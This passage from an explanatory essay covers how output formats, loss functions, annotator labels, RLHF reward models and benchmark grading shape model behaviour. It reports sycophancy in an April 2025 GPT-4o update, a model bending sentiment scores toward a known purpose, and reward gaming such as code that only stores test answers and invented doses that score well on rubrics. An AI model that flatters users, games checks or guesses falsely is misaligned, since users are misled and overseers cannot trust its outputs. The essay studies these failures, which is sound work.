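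*Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues for open answers, which can reveal opinions that researchers hadn't thought to list, but someone then has to interpret them. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort their open answers into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", which reintroduced fixed labels after the answers were given. The original text could still be checked, though, and two of the researchers read 200 answers and found the sorting almost perfect. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites another approach, in which software compares a free-text answer with the descriptions on a rating scale and picks the closest. This produced more realistic distributions than asking a model for a number directly.

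*Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both multiple choice, which makes comparison easy, and open text, which is closer to how people use chatbots. That seems sensible for research on political influence. A user who asks for help with an essay on taxes will get paragraphs, and a test in which the model chooses "agree" is weak evidence of what those paragraphs will contain.

### Required formats and accuracy

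Software often needs an answer in a fixed format, commonly JSON, which puts each piece of information into a named field. Developers can ask for the format in the prompt or enforce it through *constrained decoding*, which blocks any next piece of text that would break the format. Both methods sometimes change the substance of an answer, although they shouldn't.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on science, mathematics, logic and writing. The six models with downloadable weights all lost accuracy on average when they had to answer in a particular format. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 62.5% when it could answer freely and lost 6.6 points when the prompt asked for a format, or 8.7 points when the software also enforced it. Across these six models, most of the loss came from the request rather than the enforcement. Three of the four closed models,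 all recent, had little or no loss when the prompt only asked for a format. Letting a model answer freely and then rewrite its answer in the required format recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that the loss depends on how close a model is to the limit of its ability. Fan gave four models 100 hard mathematics problems. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, another for a long JSON answer with fields for the method, each step and a check, and a third for the same content in ordinary prose. These are the average scores for the three models with complete results:

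| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's large loss seems to conflict with the results of Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for the same model. The most likely explanation is that Fan's JSON format was long and many of Haiku's answers ran out of space. But GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even with four times as much space. Stronger models can lose accuracy too. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on competition problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

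The biggest drop in accuracy, from 60% to 10%, came when GPT-4o-mini had to submit its answer through a function call, a structured message to another program. It usually sent the answer without writing out any reasoning. When Haiku and GPT-4o-mini reasoned first and formatted their answers afterwards, they recovered between 80% and 87% of the accuracy they had lost by doing both at once.

Researchers disagree about how much enforcing an output format reduces accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.2 for Qwen3-8B. Asking for JSON without enforcing it changed the three tested models' accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that enforcement maintained or improved open models' accuracy as long as the prompt and expected format stayed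 the same.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that enforcing a format can't reduce a model's chance of giving the right answer if the reasoning is already fixed and the format permits that answer. Blocking the forbidden answers makes the permitted ones more likely. Suppose the right answer is "yes", and a model gives "yes" a probability of 40%, "no" 30% and "it depends" 30%. Allowing only "yes" and "no" raises the model's chance of being right from 40% to 40/70, or about 57%.

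The proof doesn't cover formats that restrict the reasoning itself, which may be why some experiments find large losses. It also doesn't apply when the format leaves out the right answer. If the right answer is "it depends", the constraint cuts the model's chance of giving it from 30% to zero, even though the output is always valid JSON.

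## Choosing labels and a loss function

After choosing the form of the output, a developer still needs recorded answers to compare with the model's and a penalty for each kind of error. Different penalties suit different users, and when people disagree about the right answer, someone has to decide whose answer to record.

### What each loss function favours

Suppose five patients stay in hospital for 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 days after the same operation, and their earlier records look identical. A model has to give all five the same prediction, a. As with the employer's sales forecasts, the best prediction depends on the loss function:

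| Loss function | Penalty for a patient who stays y days | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (y − a)² | The mean, 4 days |
| Absolute error | The difference between y and a, ignoring its sign | The median, 2 days |
| Zero-one loss | 0 if a equals y, otherwise 1 | The most common value, 2 days |
| Log loss | Minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to y | The whole distribution: 20% for 1 day, 40% for 2, 20% for 3 and 20% for 12 |

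Total squared error is smallest at the mean, a = 4, where its slope, 2 × (5a − 20), is zero. With absolute error, lowering the prediction slightly reduces the error for every patient below it and increases the error for every patient above it. At 4 days, four patients are below and one is above, so lowering the prediction reduces the total error, from 16 at the mean to a minimum of 12 at the median. Zero-one loss counts all errors equally, whatever their size, so the best prediction is the most common value.

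Log loss applies when the model gives a probability q to each possible length of stay. If p is the share of patients who really stay that long, the average penalty is

−(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …)

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh show in *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) that the slope of this penalty with respect to the score behind each answer is q − p. Training therefore lowers probabilities that are too high and raises those that are too low, and it stops adjusting them only when every q equals its p. A model that put 97% on "two days" and 1% on each of the other values would have an average penalty of 2.78, compared with 1.33 for a model that matched the true shares.

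A manager planning beds should want the mean, because 100 such patients will need about 400 days of care, and planning with the median would provide for only 200. The median is better for a patient who asks how long people usually stay, since three of the five went home within two days and nobody stayed for four. The most common value suits someone who needs the prediction to be exactly right, such as a relative booking a non-refundable flight home. It equals the median here, but if one of the 2s were a 1, the most common stay would be one day and the median would still be two. A single parent arranging childcare needs the full distribution, because only that shows the one in five chance of being away for twelve days.

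The patient who stayed longest also has much more influence under some losses than others. If that stay had lasted 22 days, the mean would have risen from 4 to 6, while the median and the most common value would have stayed the same. Developers often switch to absolute error because they think a few extreme cases distort the model. That can be sensible, but how extreme those cases are then has no effect on training. Log loss has a different weakness, at least when each length of stay is a separate category, because it treats 3 days and 12 days as equally far from 2.

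### The loss people care about and its substitute

Developers often can't train directly on the loss they care about. Someone building a classifier may want as few mistakes as possible, which means minimizing zero-one loss. But the usual training method repeatedly makes small changes to the model that reduce the loss, and a small change usually leaves the number of mistakes the same, so there is no direction to follow. Developers therefore train on a smoother loss instead.

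The blog post *Don’t mix the solution into the problem* gives squared error as an example and justifies it on the grounds that it is an upper bound on the error rate and that computers can minimise it. Suppose the two classes are y = 1 and y = −1, and the model chooses between them by the sign of its score s. If the sign is wrong, y and s differ by more than 1, so the squared error is more than 1, and if the sign is right, the squared error is at least 0. The average squared error can therefore never be lower than the share of mistakes.

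Squared error can be much higher than the error rate, and the two can move in opposite directions. When y = 1, a score of 3 gives the right class but a penalty of 4, whereas a score of −0.5 gives the wrong class and a penalty of 2.25. The post recommends stating the real-world problem, saying where the solution begins, and finally reporting the error rate on test data. Researchers who define their problem as minimising squared error may be surprised when a method that ignores squared error solves that real-world problem better.

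Sterkenburg discusses a neural network from 1989 that read handwritten digits from American postal codes. Its developers wanted a low error rate, but they trained it on the squared error of its ten outputs, one for each digit, because their training method needed a loss with smooth slopes, which zero-one loss lacks. The error rate was itself a substitute for what a postal service cares about, since it counts all misread digits equally. Misreading the first digit of a postal code can send a letter to the wrong part of the country, while misreading the last usually sends it somewhere nearby.

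### What majority voting does

In many datasets, the labels are based on people's opinions. Suppose a website asks 100 annotators whether a post is offensive. Eighty belong to a group in which 20% say yes, and the other twenty belong to a group in which 90% say yes, perhaps because the post is about them. In total, 34 annotators (16 + 18) call the post offensive, so a majority vote labels it "not offensive". A model trained on that label gets the same signal as if no annotator had found the post offensive.

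Majority voting gives the answer that zero-one loss would favour, the one with which the fewest annotators disagree. That answer depends on whom the website recruits. If the smaller group's share of the annotators is g, the share who say yes is

0.9g + 0.2(1 − g)

which passes 50% once g is above 3/7, or about 43%. The label would then change although the post had not. Luck matters too, because many datasets have only three annotators per item. Three people picked at random from these 100 would produce a majority for "offensive" about 27% of the time.

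*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes annotators as voters and notes that developers sometimes weight the votes by each annotator's estimated reliability. But the statistical models that do this assume that each item has one correct label and that any other answer is an error, as Hovy and Prabhumoye point out in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing* (2021). If such a model estimates reliability from agreement with other annotators, it will tend to give the smaller group even less influence, because 18 of its 20 members disagreed with the majority. Majorities can also err in the opposite direction, and Hovy and Prabhumoye cite evidence that annotators unfamiliar with a community's way of speaking mistook harmless banter for hate speech.

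A majority label can depend on very few people. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether the comments were sexist. All three annotators agreed on only 65.9% of the comments. Each group consisted of two men and one woman, so when both men disagreed with the woman, their answer became the majority label. The researchers kept the individual answers, which lets others see these cases.

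### Keeping the disagreement

Developers have several alternatives to a majority vote. Applied to the post about which 34 of 100 annotators complained, they would give the following results if the models were perfect:

| Method | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Not offensive" | That a third of the annotators disagreed |
| Soft label | 34% offensive | That most of one group objected and most of the other did not |
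| A prediction for each annotator | Yes for 18 of the 20 and 16 of the 80 | The opinions of people who were not annotators |
| A jury with six members from each group | 55% offensive | Any reason for choosing that jury |

A *soft label* is a training label that records the share of annotators giving each answer, here 0.34 for "offensive" and 0.66 for "not offensive". With log loss, the model learns to predict those shares. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared soft labels with majority-vote labels by training models on 8,000 of the 10,000 photos in CIFAR-10H, a dataset that records how many people chose each of ten labels for each photo, and testing them on the rest. Soft labels raised accuracy only slightly, from 85.7% to 86.9%, but cut the log loss against people's answers from 0.73 to 0.51. They also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from about 7 percentage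 points to 2.

A developer can get this benefit without putting the shares into the loss function, by training on one annotator's answer at a time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tried this, drawing a new answer for each photo in every round of training. On average, this gives the same penalty as a soft label. It worked as well as soft labels when all the annotators' answers were available, and slightly better when they kept only 5 to 50 answers per photo. When they gave each photo another photo's set of answers, accuracy fell to 12%, close to guessing.

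Keeping annotators' disagreement in the labels may help most with borderline cases. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones, and majority voting tended to label these as non-enthymemes. With soft labels, the model found 70.6% of the implicit cases, up from 60.8%. The training objective changed along with the labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the disagreement.

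The gains were more mixed in Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests. They trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels, and on each annotator's own answers. Average macro F1 against the majority label barely changed, at 0.765, 0.774 and 0.774. Soft labels moved the predictions closer to the annotators' answers on comments that divided them, but further away on comments they agreed on. None of the models could reliably predict which comments people would disagree about.

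Soft labels can also make people seem to agree more than they did. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) let annotators write in an emotion, then dropped those answers because the models could handle only eight preset emotions. Suppose four people choose "joy", one chooses "sadness" and five write "nostalgia". Dropping the written answers raises joy's share from 40% to 80%.

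Predicting each annotator's answer separately keeps more information, but it is difficult. The third Learning with Disagreements shared task tested both approaches on four datasets, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical relations between sentences (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). Fifteen teams took part, and the top three systems all predicted individual annotators' answers first, then combined them into soft labels. The second-place team made its predictions by showing a language model ten examples of each annotator's earlier answers (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*).

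On irony, though, the best system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that guess. Results were much better on the paraphrase and logic datasets, but those had only four annotators each, and the best systems used explanations that the annotators had written for their own labels. A website wouldn't have such explanations for a new post. Every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether any system could predict the opinions of new people.

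The choice of score affects what such systems learn to predict. For irony, Leonardelli and colleagues scored soft labels by the absolute gap between predicted and actual shares, partly because earlier research had found that log loss behaves oddly as a measure of disagreement. One team trained on absolute error and tied for first place on the irony dataset. But absolute error favours the median here too. If a model can't distinguish three posts that 0%, 0% and 90% of people find offensive, it gets the best score by predicting 0% for all three. Squared error or log loss would favour 30%, so a moderator would at least see that some of these posts may cause trouble.

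*Jury learning*, which Bazaid and Zubiaga describe as a related method, also predicts individual annotators' answers but lets the developer choose whose predictions count. In the invented example, a jury that matched the original annotators would put the post at 34%, an evenly split jury at 55%, and a jury drawn only from the smaller group at 90%. Unlike majority voting, jury learning makes the choice of voters visible. The website must still decide who should be on the jury, and the method works only if the model can predict the members' answers, which the results on irony suggest is often hard.

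### Lasting disagreement and error

Annotators also get tired, misread instructions and click the wrong button. If disagreement came only from such slips, collecting more answers should usually make one label stand out. Two older studies, described in *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), found that this often doesn't happen. In both, people decided whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false or does neither. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 people label each of nearly 500 sentence pairs and concluded that the disagreement was not just noise. ChaosNLI (2020) collected 100 answers for each of about 3,000 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and people were still divided on most of them.

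Sometimes careful annotators disagree because both answers are defensible. Hovy and Prabhumoye give the example of "social media", which one linguist might analyse as an adjective and a noun and another as a compound of two nouns, depending on how far each thinks the phrase has become a fixed term.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate such cases from mistakes by asking people to check their own work. Four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they read all the explanations, including their own, with names removed, and marked whether each made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

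By this standard, 129 of the 878 different labels were errors, and they affected 188 of the 500 pairs. After the researchers removed the errors, the pairs still had 1.5 acceptable labels on average, so there was often no single correct answer. The researchers had deliberately picked pairs on which people disagreed, so the error rate and the number of acceptable labels may differ in ordinary datasets.

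The result of the test depends on who does the checking. In one example, a text said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the claim was that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator marked the claim as false because the text mentions cents, but later rejected that explanation. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, so the label was an error according to the person who gave it but valid according to a majority of the others. Letting colleagues decide would also bring back majority voting, while letting annotators judge themselves can't catch someone who misunderstands the instructions both times.

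Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement with several sources of error:

recorded label = true label + difficulty of the item + tendency of the annotator + noise of the moment

Asking the same person twice helps separate noise from the person's tendencies, which should show up both times. Bazaid and Zubiaga did this with 96 comments, and their annotators repeated their earlier answer 93.4% of the time on average. Yet the share of comments that each of the three Moroccan annotators called sexist ranged from 33.2% to 55.3%. That gap of 22 percentage points is hard to attribute to carelessness when the annotators were this consistent. All the annotators also got at least 95% of the clear test cases right, though clear cases don't show how a person judges borderline ones.

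An annotator can answer consistently and still be wrong when the question has a factual answer. In an example from Chew and colleagues, an annotator without medical knowledge twice rejects the true claim that a lack of vitamin D can increase the risk of fractures. Chew and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether a task behaves as if all annotators were trying to report the same truth or each had their own. Such a test can't settle what a website should mean by "offensive". If the word means breaking a written rule, trained staff can correct annotators who misapply the rule. If it means hurtful to the people a post is about, the 18 objectors in the smaller group are providing the information the website's operators wanted.

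### Whether data can settle the choice of function

Some philosophers think that values enter machine learning even when everyone agrees on the labels. Suppose that inputs of 1, 2 and 3 have produced outputs of 1, 2 and 3. The function f(x) = x fits these points perfectly, but so does

g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

For an input of 4, f predicts 4 and g predicts 10. Infinitely many other functions also fit the data, so a developer can't determine which one to use from the data alone. Philosophers call this problem *underdetermination*.

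Johnson argues that developers have to fill the gap with assumptions that don't come from the data. A defender of value-free science would allow only assumptions that serve *epistemic* values, meaning aims connected with knowledge, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency with accepted theories. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson replies that nobody can separate these from social values. Someone who thinks accepted theories have ignored women has a reason to value novelty over consistency with them, so the choice between epistemic values can depend on social aims.

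Johnson also argues that an apparently neutral value, such as simplicity, can carry social assumptions. When American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992, the recommended dose was the same for men and women, because the trials had not considered average differences in metabolism. About twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should. In Johnson's view, treating the male body as the standard case was simpler, but only in a society that already gave men priority. Another of Johnson's examples is the loss function, which is supposed to reflect how bad an error is, and errors can be bad in many ways.

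One could object that the assumption in the Ambien example was false, so a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have had reason to test it. The loss function is a stronger example, because the hospital manager and the patient from the earlier example could agree on every fact about the five stays and still need different predictions.

Underdetermination alone doesn't show that the choice must rest on social values. The philosopher Kristen Intemann argued this about science in general in 2005, concluding that no version of the argument from underdetermination defeats the view that science should be value-free. Sterkenburg makes a similar reply for machine learning. He treats the loss function and the form of the output as part of stating the problem, and asks whether values must also enter when a developer decides how to learn from the data.

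Sterkenburg argues that factual beliefs can often fill the gap. A chemist who believes that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form can examine one sample of a salt and infer the form of all the others. The developers of the digit reader believed that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image was probably worth detecting elsewhere, and they built this into the network. These assumptions may be wrong, but people adopt them because they believe them.

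Some general methods also have a mathematical justification. Suppose a developer picks, from a limited class of functions, the one with the fewest errors on the training data. If the class is simple enough and the examples come independently from one unchanging source, then with enough data the chosen function will very probably be almost as accurate as the best in the class. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the best in the class is any good, so the developer relies on beliefs about the subject to choose a class likely to contain a good function.

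Dotan (2021) had tried to strengthen the case for values with "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that every learning method does badly in some possible situations. Sterkenburg accepts that the theorems make further assumptions necessary, but says that these can again be beliefs about what is likely to work for the particular problem. One well-known version of the theorem, which treats every possible situation as equally likely, implies that all methods are equally accurate on average. Treating situations this way amounts to assuming a random world in which past cases provide no information about new ones.

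In the abstract of a 2024 draft, Sterkenburg denied that a general argument from underdetermination shows that algorithms are value-laden. In the version published in April 2026, Sterkenburg accepts that they are, because turning a sound principle into a working program in practice requires many choices that the pursuit of truth doesn't dictate. For example, the digit reader's developers used squared error because it was workable, and theorists assume independent examples partly because that makes the mathematics easier. Sterkenburg also concedes that the line between stating a problem and solving it is blurred in practice, since developers may choose a loss function to suit their training method.

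He leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as social and ethical values. The distinction hardly matters for the digit reader, because squared error probably harmed nobody. It matters more for the algorithm used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers predicted medical costs partly because insurance claims made costs easy to find.

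## Choosing preferences, rewards and grades for language models

A chatbot can answer a question with almost any text, so its developers rarely have a complete list of right answers to train on. Instead, they train a language model first to predict text, and then to produce answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. They also compare models by their grades on standard tests, and those grades influence how they train the next model.

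### Likely text and true text

In the first stage, called *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, across a huge collection of documents. The usual penalty is log loss, which is smallest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the data. Suppose 60 of 100 passages about the brain say people use only 10% of it, and 40 say people use all of it. The best model by this measure gives the myth a probability of 60%. A model that gave it 1% would be closer to the truth, but its average penalty would be 2.77 instead of 0.67.

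*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to show that models' wrong answers can be familiar human errors rather than random guesses.

Cleaning up the documents would not solve the whole problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining tends to produce falsehoods even if every training document is true. Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Then

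share of errors the model writes ≥ 2 × share of test statements it misjudges − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures one way the model's probabilities fail to match the training text, and log loss pushes δ towards zero. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. So if a model misclassifies 10% of the test statements, at least about 20% of what it writes will be false.

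Birthdays are hard for language models to predict because no pattern connects a person to a date. Kalai and colleagues showed, in a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Capital cities appear often, so models rarely get them wrong.

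This doesn't make falsehoods inevitable. A system that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be very bad at predicting text. The bound applies to models that match their training text closely, and later training can make a model match that text less closely.

### Preferences on a single scale

After pretraining, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual formula for the chance that a rater picks answer a over answer b is

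P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88% of the time.

The formula assumes that a single scale of quality explains everyone's choices. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which makes them look tied even though every comparison had a clear winner.

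A simpler problem arises with only two answers when some people care much more than others:

| | Utility for 60% of raters | Utility for 40% of raters | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

If all the raters choose the answer they like more, A wins 60% of the time. Fitting this rate requires σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, so the reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, even though B has a much higher mean utility.

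Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. If the minority valued B at 1.2 instead of 10, B's mean utility would be 0.48 and A would be better on average, but the raters would make the same choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by mean utility from comparisons alone.

They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

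Mean utility isn't obviously the right standard either. It requires comparing how strongly different people feel, and it gives the most influence to those who feel most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Hidden differences and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's income or the instructions a rater followed. They prove that, with hidden context, a reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that here amounts to an answer's average chance of beating the others.

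Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. Without C in the comparisons, A would have come first. So the developers' choice of which answers to compare can change which one the chatbot learns to give, even if they only add an answer that nobody ranks first.

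*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to pick the head-to-head winner as a known weakness of the Borda count. I don't think it is always a weakness. In the example, everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last. A company might reasonably prefer an answer that few people dislike.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and their favourite, A, would win with 60%.

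The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often. In practice, raters see a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and the chatbot that writes them changes during training. The Borda count therefore only approximately predicts what a reward model will favour. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer's utility, the problem disappears and the reward model ranks answers by mean utility.

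Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of possible scores. They tested it on data from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, they checked whether each reward model gave the harmful answer a higher score than a safe one:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
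|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, using the average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, using a very low score from the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, which penalises answers that look good by one standard and terrible by another. Predicting a range did not help by itself. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots with them.

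Judging an answer by its lowest score is also a choice about whose opinion matters. It makes sense for instructions that could kill someone, but in the college example it could let students who find the grant information annoying keep it from students who need it. When developers know which standard each rater used, they can train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decide openly how to combine them.

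### The GPT-4o update

Preference signals can also go wrong because people like being agreed with. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

That May, OpenAI explained in the post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

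As a made-up example, suppose a user shares a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60, although neither reply's scores on the two signals have changed.

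OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update. The user trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

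Raters can push a model towards overconfidence as well as flattery. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and notes that reward models inherit this preference.

Training models to be helpful may even affect tasks that look like plain measurement. Altiorem's *Seeing the goal, missing the truth* summarises a study in which language models scored the sentiment of companies' calls with investors. When GPT-4o-mini was told that the scores would be used to predict share prices, its scores predicted returns better, but only for the period covered by its training data. GPT-5 scored a call by First Republic Bank at 0.3 without this information. With it, GPT-5 scored the call at −0.55 and referred to the bank's later collapse in its reasoning. The researchers attribute the effect to RLHF, but their experiment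 can't confirm this because it varied what the models knew about the scores' purpose, not how developers had trained them.

### Rewards from checkers and rubrics

For some tasks, a program can replace the raters. It might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, run tests on a piece of code, or count the words in an essay. The reward is typically 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. These programs are inexpensive to run and consistent, and flattery doesn't affect their scores.

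However, a checker gives the same reward to any two answers that pass, even if they differ greatly in other ways. Suppose a user wants a function that sorts names, and the checker tests it on three lists. A function that sorts any list gets a reward of 1, but so does one that only stores the three expected results. More tests would catch the second function, but they would not distinguish clear code from code that nobody else can maintain unless someone found a way to test for clarity. Similarly, a mathematics checker that checks only the final number will reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct one.

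This gives developers a reason to focus on what they can check. Automatic checks can easily verify an essay's length but not its insight, so a model trained only with them would learn to hit the word count and get no signal about whether the essay was worth reading.

A *rubric* extends this approach to tasks without a single right answer. Someone writes a list of criteria, and a person or another language model decides how well an answer meets each one. A rubric for medical questions might give one point each for naming a likely cause, stating a dose, listing side effects and saying when to see a doctor. If two answers meet all the criteria except the dose, an honest one that refers the user to a pharmacist gets three points, while one that invents a dose gets four unless the grader notices that the dose is wrong.

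Unlike thumbs-up ratings, rubrics list their criteria, so a doctor could object to this one and ask for a heavy penalty for invented doses. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of, and Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as graders sometimes mark wrong answers as correct.

### Grades that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has any chance of being right, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading. The exception, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still give an admission of ignorance a lower score than a fairly good answer containing falsehoods.

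Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses on the rest and gets a quarter of them right, while the other abstains:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

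p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

By the same reasoning as for the biopsies, this is higher than the score of zero for abstaining whenever p > t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for a threshold of 0.75, and 9 for a threshold of 0.9.

The team argues that existing benchmarks should penalize wrong answers, because developers will largely ignore a separate honesty test if the main leaderboards still reward guessing. Candidates in some national exams already lose points for wrong answers and are told so in advance.

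In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. They also tested reducing errors by having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer choosing by ordinary accuracy would have rejected the method even though it reduced false answers. With a penalty of 1 for errors stated in the question, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

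All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, and without the consistency check, each would have scored higher by never answering.

### Training models to abstain

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the penalty into training, giving a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If abstentions also get −1, training does not favor them over wrong answers in a group containing only those two, and it discourages them in a group that also contains a correct answer. As a result, abstention almost disappears.

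These are the average results on four sets of questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, when it could consult retrieved documents:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Training with two reward levels | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Training with three reward levels | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The three-level reward produced about 8 fewer correct answers and about 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the two-level reward. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. This is surely true for most medical questions, but it might not be for brainstorming band names. A reward of −1 for errors also fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50% for every user.

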